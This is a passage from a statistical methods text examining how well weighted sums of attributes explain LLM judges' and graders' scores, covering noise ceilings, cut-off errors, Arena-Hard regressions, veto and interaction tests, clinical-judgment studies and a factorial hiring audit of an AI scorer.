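Suppose repeated scoring puts the noise ceiling at 0.80, and the weighted sum has a held-out R-squared of 0.56. The sum then captures 70 per cent of the predictable variance. To find out why it misses the other 30 per cent, the analyst can fit a more flexible model, such as boosted decision trees, to the same attributes and training prompts. Boosted trees can learn curved relationships and interactions, which a weighted sum can't.

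If the trees reach 0.60, allowing curves and interactions added only 0.04. Neither model captures the remaining 0.20, so the analyst should look for missing attributes or better ratings. If the trees reach 0.76, the attributes contain nearly everything needed to predict the scores, and the weighted sum falls short because it leaves out curves and interactions.

Both conclusions depend on the flexible model predicting well. With a few hundred responses, boosted trees may predict worse than the weighted sum even when the grader's scores contain strong interactions. A small gap also doesn't show that the grader adds up attributes, because a veto that few responses trigger barely affects R-squared.

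The ceiling doesn't apply when the grader rates the attributes and gives its overall score in the same output, because the derivation assumed that random variation in the score was unrelated to the predictors. If the grader is unusually generous on one run, the attribute ratings and the overall score can rise together, so the weighted sum can fit the scores better than the ceiling allows. Such a fit measures how consistent the ratings and score are within one output. To test how well the sum predicts the score on the next run, the ratings and the score should come from separate runs.

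### Errors near cut-offs and on unfamiliar prompts

Many users turn a score into a pass or a fail, and a weighted sum with a high R-squared can still put many responses on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the scores and the predictions both follow a bell curve and the cut-off is at the median, a sum with an R-squared of 0.90 misplaces 10 per cent of responses. With an R-squared of 0.50, it misplaces 25 per cent.

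Least-squares predictions vary less than the scores they predict, so the weighted sum passes too few responses when the cut-off is high. If the grader passes the top 10 per cent of responses, a sum with an R-squared of 0.50 passes only 3.5 per cent at the same cut-off. The analyst should count wrong passes and wrong fails separately at the cut-off in use, or fit a logistic regression directly to the pass/fail decisions.

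Studies that compare graders with reference scores also show that overall fit doesn't indicate how accurate a grader will be at a particular pass mark. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark answers against ten-point checklists with known solutions. Its totals correlated with the correct ones at 0.921. It made the right pass/fail decision 96.1 per cent of the time with a pass mark of 4, but only 90.0 per cent with a pass mark of 6, which was closer to the average total.

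Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 LLM judges on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. At a cut-off of 600, 56 per cent of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, a harsh judge. Correcting a judge's average removes a constant offset but not disagreements about particular essays. When Nova Lite's average was corrected using 100 human-scored essays, the share of essays it wrongly failed fell to 10 per cent, but it then wrongly passed another 16 per cent.

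The last prediction test uses unfamiliar prompts. A random split puts similar prompts in both the fitting and test sets, so it gives little evidence about new kinds of task. A harder test holds out a whole source or topic, for example by fitting the weights on advice and creative writing and testing them on code. If predictions are much worse on the held-out material, the analyst can refit the weights on part of it to find out why. If refitting improves predictions a lot, the best weights differ between the two kinds of prompt. If it doesn't help, the attributes probably leave out something that matters for the new task. A sum that passes can support predictions for the kinds of task tested.

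The grader can also change while the prompts stay the same. In Sunkavalli's data, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores by an average of 133 points. Any sum fitted to the older version would have been badly wrong for the newer one. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five version changes in the study at least 86 per cent of the time, so rescoring a small fixed set of responses is an easy way to check whether a summary is out of date.

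### Schematic adherence on Arena-Hard Auto

The best-known measurement of how well a weighted sum fits LLM judges' verdicts is in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), which reports a very poor fit in some cases. The paper studies Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries from the public site Chatbot Arena. For each query, an LLM judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

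The researchers asked each judge to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. Every comparison used five labels, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", which the researchers converted to numbers from 1 to 5. The judge produced all six scores in one output.

They then asked how much of the overall verdict the five criterion scores could account for, and named the result "schematic adherence". Their linear model is an ordinary weighted sum, β₀ + Σ βⱼfⱼ, where fⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ is its weight. Their polynomial model adds squares and products:

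o = β₀ + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ βⱼⱼfⱼ² + Σ βⱼₖfⱼfₖ + ε,

where o is the overall score, ε is the error and the last sum covers each pair of different criteria once. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R-squared values, and the rest is "unexplained variance".

| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
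| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |
| Model rankings after Elo aggregation | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.0% |

The ranges cover two sets of compared models. The paper gives the average unexplained variance as about 55 per cent, but the eight fits to judges' verdicts average about 61 per cent. Including the Elo fit, which leaves no variance unexplained, would bring the average down to 55 per cent.

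The polynomial model contains the linear one, so its R-squared on the data used for fitting is never lower, and taking the larger R-squared always means taking the polynomial's. The paper doesn't report R-squared on held-out data, but this probably matters little for the individual verdicts. With 11 models answering 500 questions, there are 5,500 comparisons, so 15 extra coefficients would raise R-squared by less than 0.003 by chance. The actual gains were 0.022 to 0.037, so adding squares and products helped a little, but something else must explain the poor fits.

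Feuer and colleagues also found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. They call this "factor collapse" and conclude that the judges hardly distinguished the criteria. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of models largely stable. They took this as evidence that scoring all the criteria at once hadn't caused the problems. A stable ranking is weak evidence for that, because the correlations between criteria within individual answers could still have changed. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation between sub-scores, controlling for essay quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

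All four Arena-Hard judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the regression on 2026 judges. In the nearest later result, Cao and colleagues obtained an average accuracy of 82 per cent for 19 judges, but that figure counts correct choices and used 87 attributes, so it isn't comparable with an R-squared. Sunkavalli's judges, which included Claude Opus 4.6, had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79 between their five essay sub-scores, which is high but well below 0.93. The essay totals were sums of the sub-scores by definition, so they can't show how a judge would reach a separate overall verdict.

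### Other reasons for a poor fit

Feuer and colleagues interpret low schematic adherence as a failure to follow the rubric, which could be right, particularly if the judges' verdicts depended on qualities outside the five criteria. A regression can also fit badly for several other reasons, some of which are more consistent with these data than others.

Random variation could explain some of the misfit. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score the same answers 50 times, and found a repeat reliability of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini's R-squared on Arena-Hard, 0.738, is higher than its repeat reliability. The tasks differ, but this could happen even on a single task, because the criterion scores and the verdict came from the same output and could share their random variation. Only variation that enters after the judge has written its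 criterion scores lowers this kind of fit. A direct test would keep those scores in the prompt and regenerate the final verdict 20 times. If the verdicts varied a lot, noise would explain much of the misfit.

Coarse labels can also limit R-squared. A judge might follow a weighted sum exactly but report only whether the total is above or below a threshold. If the totals follow a bell curve, the best linear fit has an R-squared of 0.64 when half the verdicts go each way and 0.22 when 95 per cent go the same way. These figures are only a rough guide, because the Arena-Hard judges could choose from five labels for each criterion and for the verdict. Lopsided verdicts are plausible in the first set of comparisons, where the baseline was GPT-4 and most of its opponents were much smaller models. But GPT-4o-mini reached an R-squared of 0.70 on those comparisons, so lopsidedness could explain DeepSeek's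 result only if DeepSeek's verdicts were far more one-sided than GPT-4o-mini's.

When the researchers couldn't extract a score from a judge's output, they recorded a tie. This happened for 0.06 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's scores and about 13 to 17 per cent of those from DeepSeek without reasoning. If all six scores failed together, every score would be a tie, which a sensible weighted sum predicts easily. If only the criteria or only the verdict failed, and scores were balanced around a tie, a failure rate of 15 per cent would multiply R-squared by about 0.85. That would lower 0.70 to 0.60, still far above DeepSeek's 0.07 to 0.10. There is also some direct evidence from QwQ-32B without reasoning, whose failure rate was 5.2 per cent in one set of comparisons and 0.8 per cent in another, but whose unexplained variance was about 60 per cent in both.

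The judge's instructions were to consider how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that followed them would change its weights from task to task. In a regression with one fixed set of weights, those changes would appear as unexplained variance, even though the judge was following the rubric.

Whether changing weights can explain a very poor fit depends on how strongly the criteria correlate. If the criterion scores for individual answers correlate at 0.93, changing the weights hardly changes the total, so it can't explain a very poor fit. The paper doesn't state whether the 0.93 comes from individual answers or from the models' overall scores. If it comes from overall scores, the correlations for individual answers could be much lower, and changing weights could still explain the poor fit.

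A high R-squared wouldn't prove adherence either, because the regression uses whatever weights fit best, including negative ones. A judge that consistently preferred the less correct answer could therefore get the maximum score for schematic adherence.

The safest conclusion is that the five scores barely predicted DeepSeek's overall verdicts when reasoning was off, which is a good reason not to publish a table of weights for that judge. To show that DeepSeek had departed from the rubric, researchers would need to rule out noise and task-specific weights, then find something outside the rubric, such as length or order, that predicted the errors.

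### Why averages fit so much better

Arena-Hard Auto turns its verdicts into a ranking with Elo-style scores. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to wins and losses, counting a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. When Feuer and colleagues applied their linear model to GPT-4o-mini's results, R-squared was 0.703 before this step and 0.998 after it. They argue that Elo aggregation forces the preferences into a consistent order and hides the uncertainty in the original judgements.

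Ordinary averaging could produce nearly the same jump. Suppose a weighted sum accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in individual scores, and half of that comes from stable differences between models. If the total variance is 1, differences between models contribute 0.35, variation in the sum between answers from the same model contributes 0.35, and errors contribute 0.30. Averaging each model's scores over 500 questions keeps the first part and divides the other two by 500, as long as they are independent from question to question. The error variance falls to 0.0006, and R-squared rises to 0.998. If R-squared started at only 0.10, with half of the explained variance again between models, the same averaging would raise it to about 0.97.

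Researchers could check which explanation is right by fitting each model's average score without the Elo step. If R-squared were still close to 0.998, the forced consistency wouldn't be needed to explain the close fit.

The paper doesn't give the number of points in the Elo fit, but GPT-4o-mini judged about a dozen models. With one point per model, a polynomial with 21 coefficients would match any scores exactly, so its R-squared of 1.000 would be guaranteed. The linear model has only six coefficients, so its R-squared of 0.998 isn't guaranteed and is some evidence that GPT-4o-mini didn't consistently reward or penalise particular models for reasons unrelated to the five criteria, since such errors wouldn't average out.

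A good fit to a leaderboard supports predictions about average scores for similar models on similar questions, but not about individual answers. For a developer who uses the judge to choose between two drafts, the relevant figure is 0.703.

### Treating unexplained variance as bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, turned the misfit into a measure of bias. Their method estimates how far an irrelevant change, such as new formatting, moves a judge's scores. It then shrinks the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that the chance of such a change moving the results by more than a chosen tolerance stays below a set limit. They reused the four judges and the 2025 regressions, and defined the judge's sensitivity to "schematic" bias as

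S = √(1 − R²).

S is the square root of 1 − R², so it is about 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini, where R² is 0.74, and about 0.95 for DeepSeek, where R² is 0.10. It measures the typical size of an error relative to the spread of the scores. The paper describes S as the fraction of variance due to factors outside the rubric, but that fraction can't exceed 1 − R², which is 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini.

A large regression error does not establish bias either. Noise, coarse labels and weights that rightly change with the task all raise S. In this method, sensitivity means the change in scores after an irrelevant change to the input, but the regression involves no such change. The formatting test in the same paper is much closer to this definition, because the researchers reworded answers while keeping their meaning similar and measured how the scores changed.

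A small S doesn't rule out bias either. If a judge rates the longer answer as better on all five criteria and then as better overall, the criterion scores predict its verdicts perfectly. R-squared is then 1 and S is zero, even though length determined every verdict.

These problems affect the corrected scores. If schematic bias were the only bias measured, the paper's formula would shrink GPT-4o-mini's scores to less than 7 per cent of their original spread, given a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of exceeding it. If most of the misfit is noise or sensible reweighting, that shrinkage would remove real differences between answers.

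Feuer and colleagues report that the corrected scores kept 61 to 99 per cent correlation with the original rankings. But shrinking all the scores towards one value doesn't change their order, so before random noise is added, a model that ranked first because of the length of its answers would still rank first. They acknowledge that unreliable measures of bias could make the guarantee misleading. Schematic adherence seems to be one such measure, though the formatting part of the method doesn't depend on it.

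### Why good prediction doesn't validate the weights

Even a sum that passes every prediction test may have the wrong weights. Suppose a grader scores the plain average of five criteria, each with a variance of 1, and every pair of criteria correlates at 0.93. The correlation between the first criterion and the average is

√[(1 + 4 × 0.93) / 5] = √0.944 ≈ 0.97.

An analyst who rated only correctness would get an R-squared of 0.944 and a weight of 0.944 for correctness. Editing a response to make it one point more correct, with the other criteria unchanged, would raise the score by only 0.2. The analyst's weighted sum would predict the scores very well but overstate the effect of correctness nearly fivefold.

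The next table shows how the correlation between criteria affects two other summaries of the same grader. The middle correlations are the lowest and highest average correlations that Sunkavalli found between essay sub-scores.

| Correlation between each pair of criteria | First criterion alone, correlation with the true score | Weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, correlation with the true score |
|---|---|---|
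| 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.998 |

The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to publish weights. Its weighted sum gives the first criterion five times the weight of the fifth, although the grader treats them equally, and it still correlates at 0.90 with the scores when the criteria are unrelated. When the criteria correlate at 0.48 with each other, the wrong weights leave only about 4 per cent of the variance in scores unexplained, which ordinary noise could easily hide.

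In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied "improper" models, which are weighted sums whose weights don't come from an optimal fit. The weights might all be equal, for instance. Dawes argued that such sums often predicted outcomes, such as students' grades, better than expert judges did. He found that choosing relevant variables and knowing whether higher or lower values of each were better mattered more than getting the weights exactly right.

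Crude weights are often good enough for predicting a grader's scores. But very different weights can pass the same test, so passing it is weak evidence that the weights match the grader's priorities.

Critics of equal weighting replied that it works only if each attribute is coded so that more of it raises the score, and that it works better if the attributes correlate positively. Suppose a grader rewards detail and penalises length by the same amount. If the two attributes have equal variance, their sum has no correlation with the score, which depends on their difference. With plenty of data, fitted weights should also beat equal ones whenever the true weights differ enough. These objections limit Dawes's advice about prediction, but a good fit still doesn't show that the weights are correct. In the example of the five criteria, the analyst already had the signs right and ample data.

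Good prediction doesn't show that the formula has the right form either, as Hoffman warned. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), the psychologist Berndt Brehmer and his colleagues noted that linear models usually fit human judgements well even when people combine cues non-linearly, because the non-linear part tends to account for little of the variance.

Prediction can still expose some wrong weights if the test cases break the old correlations. Suppose the five criteria correlate at only 0.3 on a new set of prompts, with the same averages and variances as before. The correctness-only summary had an R-squared of 0.944 on the old prompts. If its weight is unchanged, its R-squared falls to −0.14 on the new ones, while a sum with the true weights of 0.2 still predicts perfectly. The new prompts make it easy to distinguish two summaries that were almost indistinguishable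 on the old ones. The best unfamiliar prompts for this test are therefore ones where attributes that usually rise together are less correlated.

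## Testing for thresholds, interactions and changing weights

In a weighted sum, one more point of correctness always adds the same amount to the score, regardless of the prompt or the quality of the rest of the response. Graders may not behave this way, and R-squared may be only slightly lower when they don't.

### A veto rule that passes for a sum

Take a grader that gives a response 1 if it is both correct and safe, and 0 otherwise. This is a veto rule, because strength on one check can't make up for failing the other. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one, the whole rule is

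score = x₁x₂.

Let a share p of responses pass each check, independently of the other check. As with the accurate-and-clear grader described earlier, each check's fitted weight is the share of responses that pass the other check, here p. The constant comes out at −p², and the fit is

R² = 2p / (1 + p).

The table compares a set of responses that pass each check half the time with a set that pass each check 90 per cent of the time.

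| Checks passed | Grader's score | Sum's prediction, p = 0.5 | Share of responses | Sum's prediction, p = 0.9 | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 25% | −0.81 | 1% |
| One | 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.09 | 18% |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.99 | 81% |

R-squared is 0.67 for the first set and 0.95 for the second. The grader applies the same rule to both, so the difference comes entirely from the cases. The better-fitting sum also makes the worst prediction in the table, −0.81 for a response that fails both checks, when the lowest possible score is 0. This error has little effect on R-squared because only one response in 100 fails both. With a pass rate of 10 per cent, R-squared would be 0.18.

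A sample of 200 responses from the second set has a 13 per cent chance of containing no response that fails both checks. In that case a constant of −1 and two weights of 1 fit the data perfectly, and no test on those responses could detect the veto. Before testing for a veto, the analyst should count how many responses fail each combination of checks, and write or collect more if very few responses fail a given combination.

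With enough such cases, adding the product x₁x₂ to the regression gives the product a weight of 1 and reduces the two separate weights to zero.

Logistic regression makes the veto harder to spot. A constant of −15 and a weight of 10 on each check give log-odds of 5 for a response that passes both checks, −5 for one that passes one, and −15 for one that passes neither. The predicted chances of a pass are 99.3 per cent, 0.7 per cent and practically zero, so a logistic sum with no product term reproduces the veto almost exactly. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* covers a broader family of rules, which require an option to meet a minimum number of criteria. Logistic regression can represent such rules with separate weights alone or with interactions alone, and when choices are noisy it can fit well even though its weights are a misleading guide to the rule.

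If a model fits a pass/fail grader's verdicts without a product term, that is weak evidence against a veto. A better test uses attributes with many levels. If a response with a serious factual error never passes, however clear it is, the grader is applying a veto. If outstanding clarity sometimes lets such a response pass, the grader is trading accuracy off against clarity.

Developers sometimes build vetoes into a reward on purpose. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges with a reward of −1 for output in the wrong format, 0 for picking the wrong response, and 1 for picking the right one. They added a bonus if the written critique matched a human's, but only when the judge had picked the right response.

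### Reading the errors

A veto is one of several ways a grader can depart from a weighted sum. Each tends to produce a different pattern of errors, where an error is the grader's score minus the sum's prediction. The formulas in the table use two attributes, but all of them extend to more.

| Relationship | Formula for the score | Pattern in the errors | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | No pattern, only noise | Curves and products don't improve held-out fit |
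| Curved but additive | b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) | The sign changes along one attribute, in the same way at every level of the other | Level-by-level coding, or a generalised additive model |
| Interaction | b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂ | One sign when both attributes are high or both low, the opposite sign when they differ | Product terms, variance decomposition |
| Veto rule | x₁x₂ for two pass/fail checks | Positive when both checks fail, negative when one does | Product of the checks, with enough double failures |
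| Weights that change with the prompt | b_c + w₁,c x₁ + w₂,c x₂ in context c | Rising with an attribute in one kind of prompt, falling with it in another | Separate fits by context |

If the grader is noisy, these patterns are easier to see in errors averaged over several runs.

Level-by-level coding detects nonlinear effects by giving each level of an attribute its own weight. For example, correctness might run from 1 to 5, with level 3 as the reference at zero and fitted effects of −3.0, −2.9, 0.1 and 0.2 for levels 1, 2, 4 and 5. Nearly all of the effect comes from moving from 2 to 3, so the grader has a threshold there. If the levels are equally common, a straight-line fit gives a weight of 0.94 per point, but the actual steps are 0.1, 2.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The fitted effect is 0.84 below the line at level 2 and 1.12 above it at level 3.

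An attribute such as word count has too many levels to give each one its own weight. A generalised additive model instead fits a smooth curve by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on how sharply the curve bends. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty, and a strong enough penalty makes the curve a straight line. If curves predict the scores of new responses no better than lines do, the analyst can keep the lines.

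A regression should include curved terms for single attributes, such as squares, before it includes products of two attributes. When two attributes rise together, the square of one is close to the product of both. For two normally distributed attributes with a correlation of 0.9, the square and the product have a correlation of about 0.95. A regression with products but no curved terms can therefore show an interaction between detail and length when the grader's scores only have diminishing returns to length.

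Testing many products also produces false positives. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, so at the usual 5 per cent level about two will look significant by chance. The 87 attributes of Cao and colleagues would form 3,741 pairs and produce about 187 false positives. It's safer to name a few plausible interactions in advance, or to search for them in one half of the data and test them in the other. Errors in the attribute ratings, by contrast, make real interactions look smaller. If two uncorrelated attributes have ratings with a reliability of 0.7, their product has a reliability of only 0.49, and the fitted interaction will be about half its real size.

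Variance decomposition measures all the interactions together. When the attributes are independent, the variance of a noise-free score splits exactly into parts:

Var(score) = V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂,

where V₁ is the variance of the average score across levels of attribute 1, V₂ is the same for attribute 2, and V₁₂ is the remainder, which only an interaction can produce. In the veto example, the three parts are equal when responses pass each check half the time. With a pass rate of 90 per cent, the interaction's share drops to 5 per cent. More attributes add a part for every pair, every triple and so on. The shares of the single attributes add up to the best R-squared any additive model could reach. In natural cases the attributes are correlated and the split is no longer unique, so this method belongs with factorial designs.

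To test for weights that change with the prompt, the analyst fits a separate sum to each type of prompt. Some reward models have a component that sets the weights from the prompt. A single pooled fit can hide such changes. If a grader adds a point for detail in explanations and deducts a point for it in quick factual answers, and the two types are equally common, the pooled weight is zero. Separate fits will always differ somewhat, because each uses less data. To check whether they differ by more than chance, the analyst can shuffle the type labels among the prompts, refit many times, and see whether the weights vary more between types under the real labels than under the shuffled ones. The analyst should fix the types beforehand, because sorting prompts by the size of the errors will always produce types that seem to need different weights.

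The results of all these tests depend on the scale of the score. If a grader adds up points but caps the total at 10, a nearly perfect response gets little credit for a further improvement. This shows up as an interaction, although the grader is still adding points. A score computed by multiplying attributes has strong interactions, but its logarithm is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. A claim that a grader is additive should therefore specify the scale, such as raw points or log-odds.

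### Human judges: a good linear fit and something left over

Psychologists looked for these patterns in people's judgments, and for decades they struggled to find a model that did better than the weighted sum. In the 1950s, Paul Meehl chose a task where clinicians were sure that patterns of scores mattered more than totals. Twenty-nine clinicians read 861 profiles from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire with 11 commonly used scales, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

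Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scales to each clinician's ratings. The sum's predictions correlated at 0.77 with the ratings for the typical clinician. He noted that in many earlier studies such sums had predicted judges' ratings about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed, which leaves little for a more complicated formula to explain. The sums also predicted the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the typical clinician did, with a correlation of 0.31 against 0.28, presumably because a formula applies the same weights every time. Goldberg still thought it "probably somewhat inappropriate" to use the sums to explain how clinicians combine information.

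He correlated the errors of each clinician's sum with the errors of the best sum for the diagnoses. If the clinicians' departures from their sums had been pure noise, the correlation should have been about zero. It averaged 0.08 for individual clinicians and was 0.13 when he averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, which suggests that the clinicians were picking up a little real information that a sum couldn't represent.

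In 1970, Hillel Einhorn, another psychologist, proposed formulas for non-linear judgment. His conjunctive formula multiplies the attributes together, each raised to its own power, so that one very low value pulls the result down however high the others are. A disjunctive rule gives the highest values the most influence. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, describes the conjunctive formula as an alternative to the linear model that represents a decision with several cut-offs. He also notes that linear models had approximated people's judgments well in many situations, while evidence for non-linear strategies was rare.

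*Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* puts the lack of evidence down to poor non-linear models. It instead adds one term to the sum, the "scatter" of a profile, which measures how far a single case's attributes spread around their own average. A negative weight on scatter makes weak attributes count for more (a conjunctive rule), and a positive weight makes strong ones count for more. A sum with a scatter term can reproduce the veto example exactly, because the lower of two checks equals their average minus their standard deviation. *On Detecting Nonlinear Noncompensatory Judgment Strategies* compared several such models on 12 datasets, and the scatter model fitted best, ahead of Einhorn's formulas.

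The scatter term would be a practical first check on an AI grader because it adds only one coefficient, whereas including all pairwise products of ten attributes would add 45. All the attributes must be on a common scale and coded so that a higher value of each raises the score.

Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, added a scatter term to weighted sums fitted to the judgments of Meehl's clinicians. The sums alone had an average R-squared of 0.58, and scatter raised it by only about 0.01. Yet the scatter weight was significant for 25 of the 29 clinicians. It was positive on average, which means the most pathological scales influenced judgments more than their linear weights implied. The average scatter weight was 0.162 for the 13 experienced psychologists and 0.105 for the 16 trainees. The two groups' linear weights hardly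 differed, so someone who compared only the sums would have concluded that experience made no difference to the clinicians' judgments.

Ganzach admits that curved responses to individual scales could produce the same result. If a clinician reacts more and more strongly as each scale rises, profiles with one very high score get high ratings without any interaction between scales. He reasonably prefers the disjunctive explanation because it is simpler across studies, but that does not test which explanation is correct.

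*Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (Ganzach, 1998) credits Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan with the argument that non-linear terms will add little to the variance a sum explains if raising an attribute always pushes the outcome in the same direction, whatever the other attributes are. This is a good rule of thumb, and it helps to explain why squares and products added so little to the Arena-Hard fits. It isn't a guarantee, though, because the veto rule meets the condition and the sum's R-squared still falls to 0.18 when passes are rare.

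Ganzach also showed that a small gain can hold up on new patients. Adding scatter terms to the best known linear formula for predicting the diagnoses themselves raised its correlation from 0.44 to 0.46 in one direction of testing and from 0.41 to 0.45 in the other. Earlier researchers had tried many of the clinicians' non-linear rules on the same data without beating that formula.

### The hiring study in full

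The hiring audit by Hoffmann and colleagues is the best test of additivity in an AI grader so far, because its factorial design kept the attributes independent and it covered 172,800 pairs of freelancer profile and project brief. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now several generations old, scored each pair three times at temperature 0, and the researchers averaged the results. The scores ranged from 3 to 9, with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

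The regression coded every attribute by level. The reference was a European man with a master's degree, a strong record on the platform and a perfect match to the brief. Each effect below is an average change from that reference.

| Attribute | Level | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Experience (brief asks for 5 years) | 1 year | −2.25 |
| | 9 years | +0.07 |
| Record on the platform | None | −1.2 |
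| | One project, no badge | −0.56 |
| Skills | Distant from the brief | −0.7 |
| | Close substitute | −0.3 |
| Daily rate (brief offers €400) | €300, €350, €450 or €500 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work | Brief requires on-site work | −0.5 |
| Degree | Bachelor's | −0.06 |
| Name | European female or Arabic male | +0.002 or +0.001, not significant |

This additive model had an R-squared of 0.90. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn interactions, reached 0.93 on the data used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model's scoring is "largely additive in practice".

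The effects of experience and daily rate are additive but not linear. Going from one to five years of experience raised the score by 2.25 points, while going from five to nine raised it by only 0.07, which indicates a threshold. Because the experience levels were equally common, we can calculate that a straight line would have assigned 1.16 points to the second step and reduced R-squared from 0.90 to about 0.74. The daily rate is an even clearer case, because the model penalised rates on both sides of the target. Its explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience. If the penalties were equal on both sides, a straight line would be flat and the rate would appear not to matter. Coding each level separately had already allowed for these curves, so the R-squared of 0.90 supports an additive model but is not evidence for one fixed weight per year or per euro.

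The coding also included some interactions. A preference for remote work lowers the score when the brief requires on-site work, so its effect depends on the brief. The researchers coded this dependence as a single "mismatch" attribute, which the regression treated as an ordinary additive effect. This is a sensible way to build attributes, but it means some of the additivity comes from the researchers' understanding of hiring.

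Only 2.48 per cent of pairs got different scores on different runs, and never by more than one point, so noise accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance. Nearly all of the missing 10 per cent must be systematic. The forest's extra 0.03 is a poor measure of that systematic part. Measuring fit on training data overstates a forest's accuracy, but this one still left 7 per cent unexplained in scores that hardly vary between runs, so its settings or inputs must have limited it. Some of the remainder may be additive differences in generosity between briefs. A variance decomposition would show how much comes from interactions, and the design is ideal for one, but the paper doesn't include it.

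Even if interactions made up the whole 10 per cent, "largely additive" would fairly describe the variance. But the effects in the table imply that experience alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variance in scores, so almost any model that captures the effect of experience will fit well.

To look for interactions with particular groups, the researchers added a product of each attribute with group membership:

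score = α + θ·group + Σ βₖxₖ + Σ φₖ(xₖ·group) + error.

Here θ is the group's difference from the reference when everything else matches the brief, and each φ is the difference in one attribute's effect. For profiles with Arabic names, θ was −0.026. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller than for European men, and the penalty for having no record on the platform was 0.068 points larger. An Arabic name therefore lowers a perfectly matched freelancer's score by 0.026 points, raises an inexperienced one's by 0.045, and lowers the score of one with no record by 0.094, even though the average effect is +0.001.

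Results for other groups were just as mixed. The model was harsher on women whose industry experience didn't match or whose rate was low, and more lenient when they had little experience, a bachelor's degree or a high rate. For perfectly matched profiles, a bachelor's degree lowered the score by nearly 0.10 points, but it also reduced the penalty for inexperience by 0.066 and for remote work by 0.043. The paper concludes that minority candidates are penalised more for weak signals such as low reputation or a partial skill match. That fits the reputation results for Arabic names, but penalties for inexperience and distant skills were smaller for that group.

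The weights also changed with the brief. Penalties for inexperience and for rates away from the target were heavier when the brief came from a large company than when it came from a small one. Skills, experience and reputation carried more weight when the brief allowed remote work, and inexperience carried a heavier penalty when the job was full-time. The recruiter's apparent gender made no significant difference.

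Comparing R-squared values would not have revealed the group effects. The 0.071-point difference for inexperienced freelancers with Arabic names accounts for about 0.015 per cent of the variance in scores. It is also only 3 per cent of the penalty it modifies, so the paper's phrase "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" is too strong. The additive table is fine for predicting scores, but in a fairness audit the interactions belong in the main results, because small gains in some profiles cancel small losses in others and leave the average effect of a name close to zero.

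These interactions might not hold in other settings, since the standard errors are based on 16 briefs, one prompt and one language. When the researchers repeated the study with writers of search-engine content, R-squared was 0.865 and the penalties for rates formed a similar but flatter curve. This time, women scored significantly lower on average and men with Arabic names scored slightly higher. In a separate test where the model ranked three developers at a time, skills became by far the most influential attribute, and experience and reputation had much less weight than before.

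### What to report when one sum isn't enough

The smallest change that repairs the fit is usually the best one to publish. If the problem is a curved relationship, the analyst can replace the single weight with the effect of each level, as in the hiring table. Readers will understand "−2.25 below the required experience, +0.07 above it" faster than an average slope.

A strong interaction is easiest to read in a small grid of average scores, for example with rows for correct and incorrect responses and columns for short and long ones. Once the regression includes the product of two attributes, their separate weights aren't useful on their own, because each gives the effect of its attribute when the other is zero, and there may be no responses with a value of zero. If the grid shows a veto, the summary should state it first and then give the weights for responses that pass.

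When weights change with the prompt, the analyst can report a separate column of weights for each context and state how common each context is. If there isn't enough data for that, reporting a pooled weight with its range across contexts is more honest than publishing separate columns that are mostly noise.

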